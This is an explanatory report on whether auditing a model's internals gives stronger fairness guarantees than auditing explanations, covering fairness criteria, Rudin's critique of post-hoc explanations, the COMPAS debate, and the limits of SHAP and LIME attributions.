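# Do audits of a model's internals give stronger fairness guarantees than audits based on explanations?

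## What do the two kinds of audit look at, and what is a fairness guarantee?

Banks, employers, courts and hospitals use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, bail or a treatment. A fairness audit checks such a model against a stated standard of non-discrimination, usually with respect to a protected attribute such as race or sex. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists several laws that now require audits, including New York City's Local Law 144, which requires an independent auditor to examine automated hiring tools for bias before their first use and every year after that.

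In an explanation-based audit, the auditor relies on accounts of why the model made its decisions. The company may write these accounts, a separate method may produce them after training, or the model may generate them itself. In an internal audit, as this report uses the term, the auditor inspects the model's parts and the data used to train it. Testing the model's outputs uses neither kind of evidence, so it is a useful baseline for judging both audits.

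In our example, a lender holds features X for each applicant, such as income, debts, postcode and payment history, and perhaps a protected attribute A, such as race. The model is a function f that turns these into a decision, Ŷ = f(X, A), where Ŷ = 1 means approval. Y is the true outcome, with Y = 1 for an applicant who repays, or would repay if given the loan. The notation follows *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). A lender may leave A out, so that Ŷ = f(X), but this does not ensure fairness, because other features often predict A (a postcode can stand in for race). Hardt and colleagues dismiss this approach, known as "fairness through unawareness", for that reason.

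### What an auditor may be given

An auditor with the least material has only a set of explanations, for example that one applicant was refused because of high debt and another because of a short credit history. With query access, the auditor can also submit made-up applications and record the decisions, sometimes with a score or probability. Logs contain the decisions on real applicants, but the auditor cannot choose who those applicants were.

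Weights are the learned numbers that determine f, and activations are the intermediate numbers that f computes for a particular applicant. An auditor who has both can rerun the model, trace a decision and change an intermediate step. Training data and documentation are outside f and relate to how it was developed. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), documentation includes design decisions, checkpoint histories, the results of a company's own tests and descriptions of who is responsible for what.

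Writers on auditing usually sort all this into black-box, grey-box and white-box access, and they do not agree on where the lines fall. For Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, white-box access means weights, activations, gradients and the ability to train the model further, while training data and documents form a separate "outside-the-box" category. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) puts training data under white-box access and uses "grey-box" for someone who holds the logs and settings of a deployed system but not its weights. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, use "grey-box" for an auditor who sees scores, and note that some people say "white-box" for one who sees logits, the raw numbers behind those scores. Such an auditor has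 never seen a weight. It is safer to name the things the auditor holds. (Whether queries alone are enough is in dispute: Casper and colleagues think not, while Cen and Alur regard them as the minimum that every auditor should get.)

"Internal audit" is an even more confusing term, because most of the literature uses it to describe who does the auditing. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) follows ordinary corporate usage, in which internal audit is a management function that reports to the board. This function is standard in listed companies and financial firms, and some organisations contract it out. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for an audit that a company's own employees carry out before launch. Cen and Alur класс an outside firm that the company hires, such as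 a consultancy that a bank pays to check its credit model, as an external auditor. *AI auditing* (2024) would class the same firm as internal, because it counts anyone with a contract with the audited company as internal.

Here an internal audit is an audit of the model's internals, whoever carries it out, though the term can also mean an audit by a company's own staff. The two senses overlap in practice because staff tend to have access that outsiders lack, which Raji and colleagues give as a main advantage of employee audits. But a bank's compliance team may only compare approval rates, and a regulator may obtain the weights. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) also treats the auditor's role and access as related but separate. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), outside stakeholders and the public do not see audits by a company's own team as credible and independent.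 That doubt is about the auditor's employer, so it would not apply to an independent expert with access to the same weights.

### Which property?

Demographic parity is a comparison of approval rates. The demographic parity gap is

Δ = |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)|

where P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) is the share of group 0 that the lender approves. The gap depends only on outputs and group membership. This is probably why Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that more queries and more computing power helped simulated auditors estimate it better than access to hidden layers did.

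Equalized odds brings in the true outcome. It requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

Applicants who would repay must have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to (equal true positive rates), and the same must hold for applicants who would default (equal false positive rates). Equal opportunity, a weaker criterion, requires this only for applicants who would repay.

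Some invented figures show how the criteria come apart.

| | Group A = 0 | Group A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 80 | 40 |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 60 of 80 (75%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Approved, among those who would default | 4 of 20 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Approved overall | 64% | 42% |
| Repay, among those approved | 94% | 71% |

This lender satisfies equalized odds exactly and has a demographic parity gap of 22 percentage points. A lender with perfect foresight that approved all applicants who would repay, and only those, would have a gap of 40 points. Hardt and colleagues consider this a flaw in demographic parity. They also repeat an older objection, that a lender can close the gap by approving applicants likely to repay in one group and choosing carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each group.

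Individual fairness concerns pairs of people, so no table of group rates can settle it. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, state it as

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), for every pair of applicants x and y.

M(x) is the pair of probabilities, of approval and of refusal, that the lender's procedure assigns to applicant x. D measures how far apart two such pairs are, and d measures how different two applicants are for the purposes of credit. In words, similar applicants must have similar chances of approval. The difficulty is choosing d, because someone has to decide which applicants are alike, and an auditor will not find that measure in the model's weights. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it.

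Researchers who try to prove fairness mathematically mostly use a narrower version that avoids this problem. As Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, write it (with slightly different symbols), the requirement is

f(x, a) = f(x, a′), for every x and every two values a, a′ of the protected attribute.

Two applicants who agree on everything except A must get the same decision. A model that never receives A meets this requirement automatically, whatever it does with postcodes, so the property is weaker than its name suggests. (Counterfactual fairness also follows the consequences of a different A through to the other features, which takes assumptions about causes in the world.)

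The last row of the table points to a further problem. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, starts from an identity that holds within any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the base rate (here, the share who would repay), and PPV is the share of positive predictions that come true. If p differs between two groups and PPV is the same in both, FPR and FNR cannot both be the same across the groups. In the table the error rates are the same for both groups, so PPV has to differ, and it is 94% for one group and 71% for the other. Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A given score meant roughly the same risk for Black and white defendants, but the false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for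 white ones.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people with a positive outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people with a negative one. A score can satisfy all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. It can approximately satisfy them only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies however the score is computed, so even full access to a model's internals doesn't let an auditor avoid it. An auditor therefore can't guarantee that a model is fair without saying which fairness property is meant.

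### What kind of guarantee?

After naming the property, the auditor can vouch for it in three main ways: with a statistical bound on a measured gap, a formal proof over all inputs, or a finding about how the model reaches its decisions.

A statistical bound is a statement such as "the parity gap is below 0.05", produced by a procedure with a known, small chance of error. Strictly, it applies only to the population that the auditor sampled. Pitsiorlas and colleagues test whether a credit model's gap is at most some tolerance δ by querying one fixed model on a fixed pool of cases. They state that the verdict holds for that pool and not for an unobserved population. If a bank opens branches in a new region, the verdict does not cover the new applicants. When the true gap is close to δ, the auditor often runs out of queries before reaching a verdict.

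A fairness guarantee also depends on which error the test controls. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) gives a test for decisions that arrive over time. The chance of ever declaring a fair model unfair stays below a chosen level α, however long the auditor keeps watching. This protects the lender from a false accusation but does not by itself certify the lender, because finding no evidence of a gap does not show that the gap is small. To show that, the auditor has to start from the assumption that the gap is too large and collect enough evidence to reject it.

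A bound of this sort fails if the sample does not represent the applicants or if the group labels are wrong. Equalized odds is also harder to check from logs, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so Y is missing for all of them. The bound may also stop holding when the model or the population changes. Chugg and colleagues extend their test to cover such changes during monitoring, but a one-off audit covers one version of the model. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) examines which replacements for the model would keep the audited parity value. A replacement that keeps this value can still approve quite different people.

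A formal proof covers every possible input in a stated domain (working hours between 1 and 100 a week, for example), however rare, rather than a sample of people. For the narrow version of individual fairness, the auditor uses the network's weights to try to show that no applicant in the domain would get a different decision if only A changed. A single counterexample refutes the property, even if no real person has ever had that combination of features. A model that passes may still have an approval gap of any size between groups.

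The attempt can end in a proof, a counterexample or no answer, and proofs have been hard to obtain. Zhang and Sun cite an earlier effort to verify 25 classifiers, which produced 19 counterexamples, 6 undecided cases and no proofs. An undecided case is not evidence of unfairness, since the software may have run out of time. Even a completed proof depends on an accurate description of the system. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) states that its search tool for unfair pairs can establish that there are none only if the decision rule and the input limits are encoded exactly and the search is exhaustive. A proof does not cover the model after its weights are retrained, or applicants outside the stated input ranges.

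Finally, an auditor may want to know how the model reaches its decisions. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy use as an intermediate computation that is closely associated with the protected class and influences the output. Its example is a bank that lends by zip code, in a place where some zip codes are mostly white and others mostly Black. If the bank approves the mostly white zip codes, it is using a proxy for race. If it approves a set of zip codes unrelated to race, zip code still affects the decision, but there is no proxy use. In another variant, the bank approves the mostly white zip codes and also people with little interest in a loan, who would probably turn one down. Race and approval are then unassociated and the parity gap is zero, but the model still uses the proxy. The bound on the gap and the finding of proxy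 use are both correct, because they concern different properties.

A finding of this kind covers the steps the auditor examined in one version of the model. It also depends on the population, since a zip code that tracks race in one city may not do so in another. The finding doesn't settle whether a particular proxy use is acceptable, for instance because of business necessity. Datta and colleagues leave that to human judgement.

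Large language models have no such readable steps, so the auditor has to intervene on activations. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) describes a simulated credit audit that pushes the model's activations along a direction representing gender and measures how far the predictions move. The model passes if the average movement is below a threshold. The result depends on the test profiles, the threshold, and how well the direction captures gender, and a poor choice of any of these could make a biased model look neutral.

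Explanations are also evidence about how the model reaches its decisions. "Refused because of high debt" is a claim about what happened inside f. Its value to an auditor depends on its faithfulness, which is the degree to which it reports what the model computed rather than just matching the output. An auditor who has the weights can try to check the claim against the computation, but one who doesn't has to test it from outside the model or trust the lender.

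## Why does Rudin reject explanations of black-box models?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts, lenders and hospitals should use models that people can follow, rather than rely on explanations of black-box models. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend, if its owner keeps it secret, or both. She mostly uses "explanation" to mean a post-hoc explanation, which is a second, simpler model that someone builds afterwards to reproduce most of the black box's behaviour. Below, f is the black box and g is the explanation.

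### The argument

If g gave the same answer as f for every possible applicant, the lender could use g instead and wouldn't need a black box. So if f is too complicated for people to follow, any g they can follow must give a different answer for at least one possible applicant.

This seems right for stand-in models, the kind Rudin has in mind, but it does not cover everything that people call an explanation. The statement "This model does not take race as an input" can be entirely true of f while leaving out nearly everything else about it. Rudin describes a credit model with hundreds of separate grounds for refusal, such as a recent delinquency combined with a high percentage of delinquent accounts. Any one ground is enough, so the lender can give a refused applicant a one-line reason that is exactly correct, even if the whole model would fill several pages. This depends on the model's form,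 and a deep network has no similar structure. Partial explanations of networks can also leave out too much to be useful. Rudin's example is the saliency map, which shows the parts of an image a network relied on. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

The next premise concerns how much error is tolerable. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, people cannot trust the explanations or the black box. For an individual applicant this is persuasive, because she can't tell whether hers is one of the wrong ones. An auditor who wants to know the demographic parity gap is in a different position. If g disagrees with f on a share ε₀ of group 0 and ε₁ of group 1, then the gaps Δ of the two models satisfy

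|Δ(f) − Δ(g)| ≤ ε₀ + ε₁

If f and g disagree on 10% of each group, a 30-point gap in g means a gap of 10 to 50 points in f, so the auditor can conclude that f has a gap. A 5-point gap in g means a gap of anywhere from 0 to 25 points in f, so the auditor can't tell whether f has one. The auditor also needs the disagreement rate for each group separately, because if group 1 makes up a tenth of applicants, an explanation that is right 90% of the time overall could be wrong about everyone in that group.

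However, the auditor needs f's decisions on a sample from each group to measure ε₀ and ε₁, and she could use those decisions to calculate f's gap directly. An imperfect explanation is therefore usable for measuring group gaps, but mostly pointless. It is more useful for suggesting what to test. If g gives postcode a lot of weight, the auditor can submit pairs of applications to f that differ only in postcode. Any difference in the decisions shows that f responds to postcode, even if g is a poor approximation of f. But if g suggests nothing to test, that is not evidence that f is fair.

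Rudin puts more weight on her remaining premise, that an explanation model can match the black box's outputs almost perfectly while using completely different features. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both, an explanation model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule that predicts arrest based on whether a person is Black. That rule would not describe how the original model computes its predictions.

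In an extreme version of the earlier zip-code example, everyone in zip code N is white and everyone in zip code S is Black. The rules "approve zip code N" and "approve white applicants" then give identical decisions on every real application, but an auditor who reports the second rule has still misdescribed a lender that uses the first. More data from the town would not reveal the error. Reading the model would reveal it, and so would testing a made-up application from a Black resident of zip code N, if the auditor can submit one.

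In that sense this is the strongest of the three premises, since it holds even when the explanation matches the model on every real applicant. But it does not show that the misdescribed model is fair. "Approve postcode N" is a clear case of proxy use and produces a very large parity gap. The race-based rule is an accurate summary of the model's predictions, and Rudin suggests calling such rules "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

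### The COMPAS dispute

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending made by Northpointe, now called equivant. The score is still in use. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* covers four years of its use at a New Mexico jail.

In 2016 the US news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes its logistic regression on 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which estimated the odds of getting a medium or high score instead of a low one. The regression controlled for age, sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years. The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477, with a standard error of 0.069, and ProPublica reported that they were 45% more likely than white defendants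 to get a higher score. The 45% figure applies to a man between 25 and 45 with no prior offences, a felony charge and no later offence, whose chance of a medium or high score under the regression is about 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black.

Rudin considers this regression an explanation model that includes race, and says ProPublica wrongly concluded from it that COMPAS depends on race. The criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp had already objected, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, that ProPublica's statistics were faulty and failed to show racial bias in COMPAS. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* makes the more modest claim that Black defendants had greater odds of a high score and that the other variables in the regression could not explain the difference. This claim is about an association, and its reliability depends on the quality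 of the regression's controls.

The control for age is the weak point. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to work out how COMPAS uses age without access to its formula. Northpointe's guide for practitioners presents the violent-crime score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and several subscales, such as history of violence. Rudin and colleagues plotted defendants' raw scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age. If the subscales can only add to the score, the lowest score should belong to someone for whom they add nothing, and the lower edge of the plot should show the contribution of age alone. This takes one assumption about the data and three about the model:

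- For most ages, the data include at least one person whose age at first arrest equals their current age and who has the lowest possible risk on every subscale.
- The raw score is a sum of separate terms, one for each input.
- Only the terms for age and age at first arrest can be negative.
- At a given age, the score is lowest when age at first arrest equals current age and the subscale terms are zero.

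The lower edge was curved, whereas a linear formula would give a straight one. For the general reoffending score, Rudin and colleagues fitted the edge with three line segments (a linear spline), using 100 people who seemed to meet the data assumption.

| Age | Contribution of age to the raw score |
|---|---|
| Up to 33.27 | −0.056 × age − 0.181 |
| 33.27 to 49.82 | −0.033 × age − 0.961 |
| 49.82 and over | −0.021 × age − 1.534 |

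They could only partly check the data assumption because they had no questionnaire items on work and education or substance abuse. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm the reconstruction.

Rudin's 2018 article and Rudin, Wang and Coker's preprint (2018) criticise ProPublica for assuming that the score depends linearly on age. ProPublica's regression actually sorted defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), as the final version of the 2020 article correctly says. The objection still works because the regression treats everyone aged 25 to 45 alike, while the contribution of age on the fitted curve falls by about 0.87 points across that band. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, and the curve gives a difference of about 0.34 points between those ages. Because the regression had no variable for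 age within the band, some of that difference could appear as an effect of race.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from the scores and used criminal history, with and without race, to predict the remainder. Adding race reduced the typical error slightly, from 0.573 to 0.562 in a linear model and from 0.521 to 0.506 with boosted trees. They concluded that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" after accounting for age and criminal history.

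This may understate the difference, because a small fall in average error is compatible with a noticeable gap between groups. If race is coded as two groups, the fall in the linear model's error implies, very roughly, a gap of 0.2 points or more between otherwise similar defendants, about the same as a four-year difference in age for someone under 33. Some questionnaire items that were missing from the data, such as how hard it is to find a job above minimum wage, are close to measures of social class and could account for the gap, so it need not mean that COMPAS uses race.

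In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), Fisher, Rudin and Dominici studied how much a class of models that predict COMPAS scores well can rely on race and sex. They measured reliance as the ratio of a model's error after swapping those variables between people to its error before, so 1 means no reliance. The ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.56 across these models. Someone without access to COMPAS's internals therefore can't tell from these data whether it ignores race and sex or makes modest use of them.

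#### The replies

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe that the formula in the guide was an informal description for practitioners, and that transformations of variables were beyond its scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) answered them and five other commentators in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. They pointed out that the "informal description" was an equation, and took the reply as a sign that their curve was probably right.

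Jackson and Mendoza had a better objection to the evidence that the curve captured all of the effect of age. Rudin and colleagues had compared models with and without age to show this, but the models without age still included age at first arrest. In their rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues replied that they could find no dependence on age at first arrest. This does not fully answer the objection, because age at first arrest could stand in for age in the comparison even if COMPAS ignored it. Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues redid the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship with criminal history, so their original finding that criminal history mattered little may be partly due to using the wrong inputs.

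equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* had already objected, about a different study, that most of the questionnaire's 137 items assess a person's needs and are not inputs to the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violent-crime score uses at most 26. This weakens one of Rudin's arguments against complicated models, that typing errors are inevitable. If 1% of entries are wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain an error, compared with about 23% of forms with 26.

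Jackson and Mendoza said that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables and scoring logic. If so, an auditor working for such an agency could have looked up whether race is an input and how age affects the score. The rejoinder replies that defendants have no such access. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, added that judges understand the secret formula no better than the defence does, although the Wisconsin Supreme Court had defended its use in 2016 on the grounds that judges are free to discount the score.

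In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Alexandra Chouldechova agreed that transparency matters but argued that a simple public formula is not enough. Judges consider a risk score but make the decision themselves, so an auditor who knows the formula still doesn't know how judges use it. She also argued that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to find in a simple model, and cited two studies, of a healthcare algorithm and of commercial face analysis, in which simple statistics exposed unfairness. Rudin and colleagues reply that bias is often much easier to detect in an interpretable model, and that interpretability has other benefits, such as catching errors and protecting due process. The point about other benefits is fair, but those benefits give an auditor no further help in measuring group disparities.

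#### The error rates

ProPublica also found the gap in false positive rates described earlier (45% against 23%). The opposite error was more common for white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants had a low score. These rates come from simple counts, so they don't depend on the regression or on any assumption about age or the formula. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

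Rudin and colleagues dispute what the gap shows. They tested a rule that predicts arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, because they were younger on average. By ProPublica's standard, then, age is an unfair predictor. In their abstract, Rudin and colleagues call the age rule "as 'unfair' as COMPAS", although their own comparison shows a larger disparity for COMPAS (about 21 points in ProPublica's unrounded figures). The age rule does show that unequal error rates can arise without any use of race, but COMPAS fails equalized odds whatever the cause. Publishing the formula would have settled the argument about age, but not the one about unequal error rates.

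### Interpretable models as an alternative

Rudin recommends replacing a black-box model rather than inspecting its internals. COMPAS suits her case unusually well because, judging by its documentation, it is secret but simple enough that anyone who had the formula could follow it. A large neural network with published weights is not secret, but it is still a black box because no person can follow the calculation. Rudin accepts that access to such a network helps, since the auditor knows which variables it uses and can try to analyse its parts. Her argument leaves open how far researchers can now do that with large networks.

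Her example of a replacement comes from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of rules. On the Broward County data it produced the following model:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
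4. In all other cases, predict no arrest.

CORELS minimises the share of training cases that the list misclassifies, plus a penalty λ for each rule. With λ = 0.01, a rule has to improve training accuracy by at least one percentage point to be included. The search took under a minute on these data, and it guarantees that no other rule list from the allowed set scores better on this measure. According to Rudin, the resulting list has similar true and false positive rates to COMPAS.

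With a list like this, an auditor doesn't have to choose between explanations and internals, because the explanation is the model. The model can still be unfair. Its first rule uses sex, so it predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record. That is a complete proof that the model violates the narrow version of individual fairness with respect to sex, and it takes a few seconds. To check error rates, however, an auditor needs outcome data. Rudin and colleagues used such data to report that a very simple model based on age and prior offences is just as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition.

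#### Is there a cost in accuracy?

Rudin says that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of incomes and debts, once someone has prepared the data properly. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and being able to interpret the results and fix the data helped more. The company FICO asked entrants in its 2018 credit-scoring competition for a black box with an explanation. One team submitted an interpretable model instead, and Rudin reports that it did no worse.

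Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models in many fields. A finite dataset usually permits many different models of nearly the same accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. If that set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that people can understand. This argument does not prove that such a model exists for any particular problem, and finding one can be computationally hard.

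Recent evidence is mixed. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) cites earlier work in which explainable boosting machines, which add up a separate contribution from each feature, were about as accurate as leading black-box methods such as XGBoost. But a newer kind of opaque model has since appeared, the tabular foundation model, a large network that makes predictions on new tables from the examples it is given. *TabTune* (2025) reports that these models typically beat XGBoost and similar methods by 2 to 4 percentage points, with accuracies of about 85–88% against 83–86%. XGBoost is itself opaque, so this is not a direct comparison with interpretable models. If those only match XGBoost, though, they now fall slightly behind. (The more accurate models were not especially even-handed: their approval rates, or the equivalent, differed between groups by 28 to 30 points.)

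Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, tried to make such a model more transparent without losing accuracy. They replaced its last layer so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of training examples, and matched existing tabular foundation models across 55 datasets. An auditor could see which past borrowers counted towards a refusal, and how much, but the earlier layers, which determine how similar two borrowers are, remain a large network. The result therefore supports Rudin on accuracy only if a model with a transparent last step counts as interpretable. She would probably consider it a step in the right direction, since she praises image classifiers with a similar design, which compare parts of a picture with learned examples and are about as accurate as the networks they are based on.

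Rudin's evidence for her claim does not cover language models. Text does not come as a short list of meaningful features, and she names images and speech as fields where the choice of algorithm does affect performance. The widely used language models are all large neural networks, and a list of three rules could not replace one that processes loan applicants' letters. A lender could have the language model fill in a few named fields and pass those to a simple scoring rule. An auditor could then read the rule, but the step from letter to fields would still be a black box and could introduce discrimination.

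For structured data, Rudin suggests that governments ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives, which would at least make them try some. She expects resistance from companies that profit from secret models, and she concedes that interpretable models can take more computation and expertise to build. She also warns that too broad a ban could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would help.

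## What can explanations alone tell an auditor about discrimination?

Rudin mainly worries that an explanation may misdescribe the model. But even a perfectly faithful explanation may not tell an auditor whether the model discriminates. Three common methods, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, each explain one decision at a time and don't require the model's weights.

### How the methods work

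From here on, f gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, such as a probability of approval, with a yes-or-no decision as a special case.

LIME fits a simple model to f in the neighbourhood of one applicant x:

1. Make n altered copies of the applicant, z₁ to zₙ, with slightly different incomes, debts and so on.
2. Run f on every copy.
3. Fit a linear model g(z) = b + w·z to the results, choosing b and w to minimise

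Σᵢ πᵢ (f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² + λ‖w‖²

The weight πᵢ is larger for copies closer to x, and λ keeps the coefficients small. The explanation is the list of coefficients w, one for each feature. A large positive coefficient on income means that the model gives applicants similar to this one higher scores when their incomes are higher.

SHAP borrows a method from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a payoff among the players who produced it. Here the players are the features. Let v(S) be the average score when the features in the set S are fixed at the applicant's values and the others vary across the population. With m features, the attribution to feature j is

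φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The second bracket is the change in the average score when j is fixed too. The factorials average this change over all the orders in which one could fix the features. If race and postcode are the only features, there are two orders:

φ(race) = ½ [v(race) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(race, postcode) − v(postcode)]

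The attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. Twenty features have over a million subsets, so software usually estimates the attributions from a sample of them.

Two versions of SHAP are in use. The marginal version lets the unfixed features vary over the whole population. The conditional version lets them vary only among people who share the fixed values, so fixing race also shifts the likely postcodes. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), gives the conditional formula.

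A counterfactual explanation is the input closest to the original that gets a different decision. For example, a lender might tell a refused applicant that she would have been approved with £2,000 less debt. The closest input depends on how the lender weighs, say, £1,000 of income against a year of credit history.

### A faithful explanation that misses a 90-point gap

Suppose a lender's model receives both race and postcode but decides on postcode alone. It approves everyone in the favoured postcodes and refuses everyone else. If 95% of group 0 and 5% of group 1 live in those postcodes, the groups' approval rates are also 95% and 5%, so the demographic parity gap is 90 percentage points.

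LIME gives race a coefficient of about zero, because changing race in the copies never changes the result. For every refused applicant, the counterfactual explanation changes the postcode to a favoured one and leaves race unchanged. Marginal SHAP gives race exactly zero. All three are correct, because the direct effect of race in the model, meaning the change in output when race changes and every other input stays fixed, is zero.

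Conditional SHAP gives a different result. The table compares this model with a second one that has a gap of 100 points because it decides on race alone and approves everyone in group 0. The figures are for a group 0 applicant in a favoured postcode, with groups of equal size.

| Model decides on | Version of SHAP | Attribution to race | Attribution to postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | Marginal | 0 | 0.5 |
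| Postcode | Conditional | 0.225 | 0.275 |
| Race | Marginal | 0.5 | 0 |
| Race | Conditional | 0.275 | 0.225 |

The marginal version of SHAP separates the two models perfectly, but an auditor who looks only at the race column would clear a lender with a 90-point gap. The conditional version gives race a substantial share in both cases, so it detects the disparity but hardly separates a lender that uses race from one that uses postcode. It also adds little for an auditor who wants to measure the gap. Calculating the conditional values requires v(race), the approval rate of the applicant's group, and she can get the gap directly by subtracting one group's rate from the other's.

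As with Rudin's stand-in models, the explanations are more useful as a lead, since they all point to postcode. For a model this simple, she could then calculate the gap from a census of who lives where.

The attribution to race can also be large when the groups' approval rates are equal. Suppose half of each group lives in the north of a town and half in the south, and the lender approves group 0 applicants from the north and group 1 applicants from the south. Both groups have an approval rate of 50%, but the attribution to race is 0.25 for everyone approved and −0.25 for everyone refused. An auditor could see from these attributions that race affects every decision, but she would miss this if she compared only approval rates.

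### What does a zero attribution rule out?

In the postcode example, the zero was at least right about the direct effect of race. For a single applicant, SHAP doesn't guarantee even that. In another invented town, half of each group again lives in the north, and the lender approves applicants with these probabilities:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 60% | 20% |
| Group 1 | 50% | 50% |

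For a group 0 applicant in the north, fixing race first lowers the average chance of approval by 5 points, from 45% to 40%. Fixing race after postcode raises the average by 5 points, from 55% to 60%. The two changes cancel, so the attribution to race is zero, even though the applicant's chance of approval would fall by 10 points if she belonged to group 1. For a group 0 applicant in the south, the attribution is −10 points, so an auditor who checked both applicants would see that race matters.

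Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a much more general result about what attributions can reveal. They consider someone who uses an attribution to choose between two hypotheses about f near an applicant, for instance that the score rises with income or that it falls. The theorem has four conditions:

- The attributions add up to the applicant's score minus the average score (completeness).
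- If f is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own term alone (linearity).
- The feature is continuous, and the population used for the average includes people outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave in any chosen way near the applicant and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

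SHAP meets the first two conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, a related method for neural networks. Under these conditions, any rule for choosing between the hypotheses from the attribution alone satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting the second hypothesis when it is true, and specificity is the worst-case chance of accepting the first when it is true. Ignoring the attribution and flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, so the theorem rules out any guarantee better than guessing.

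If a model uses only income, the SHAP attribution to income is the applicant's score minus the average score. An applicant who scores 0.6 when the average is 0.6 gets an attribution of zero, whether scores near her income are rising, falling or flat. Changing the scores of people with very different incomes would shift the average and could give her almost any attribution, without affecting how the model treats people with incomes like hers.

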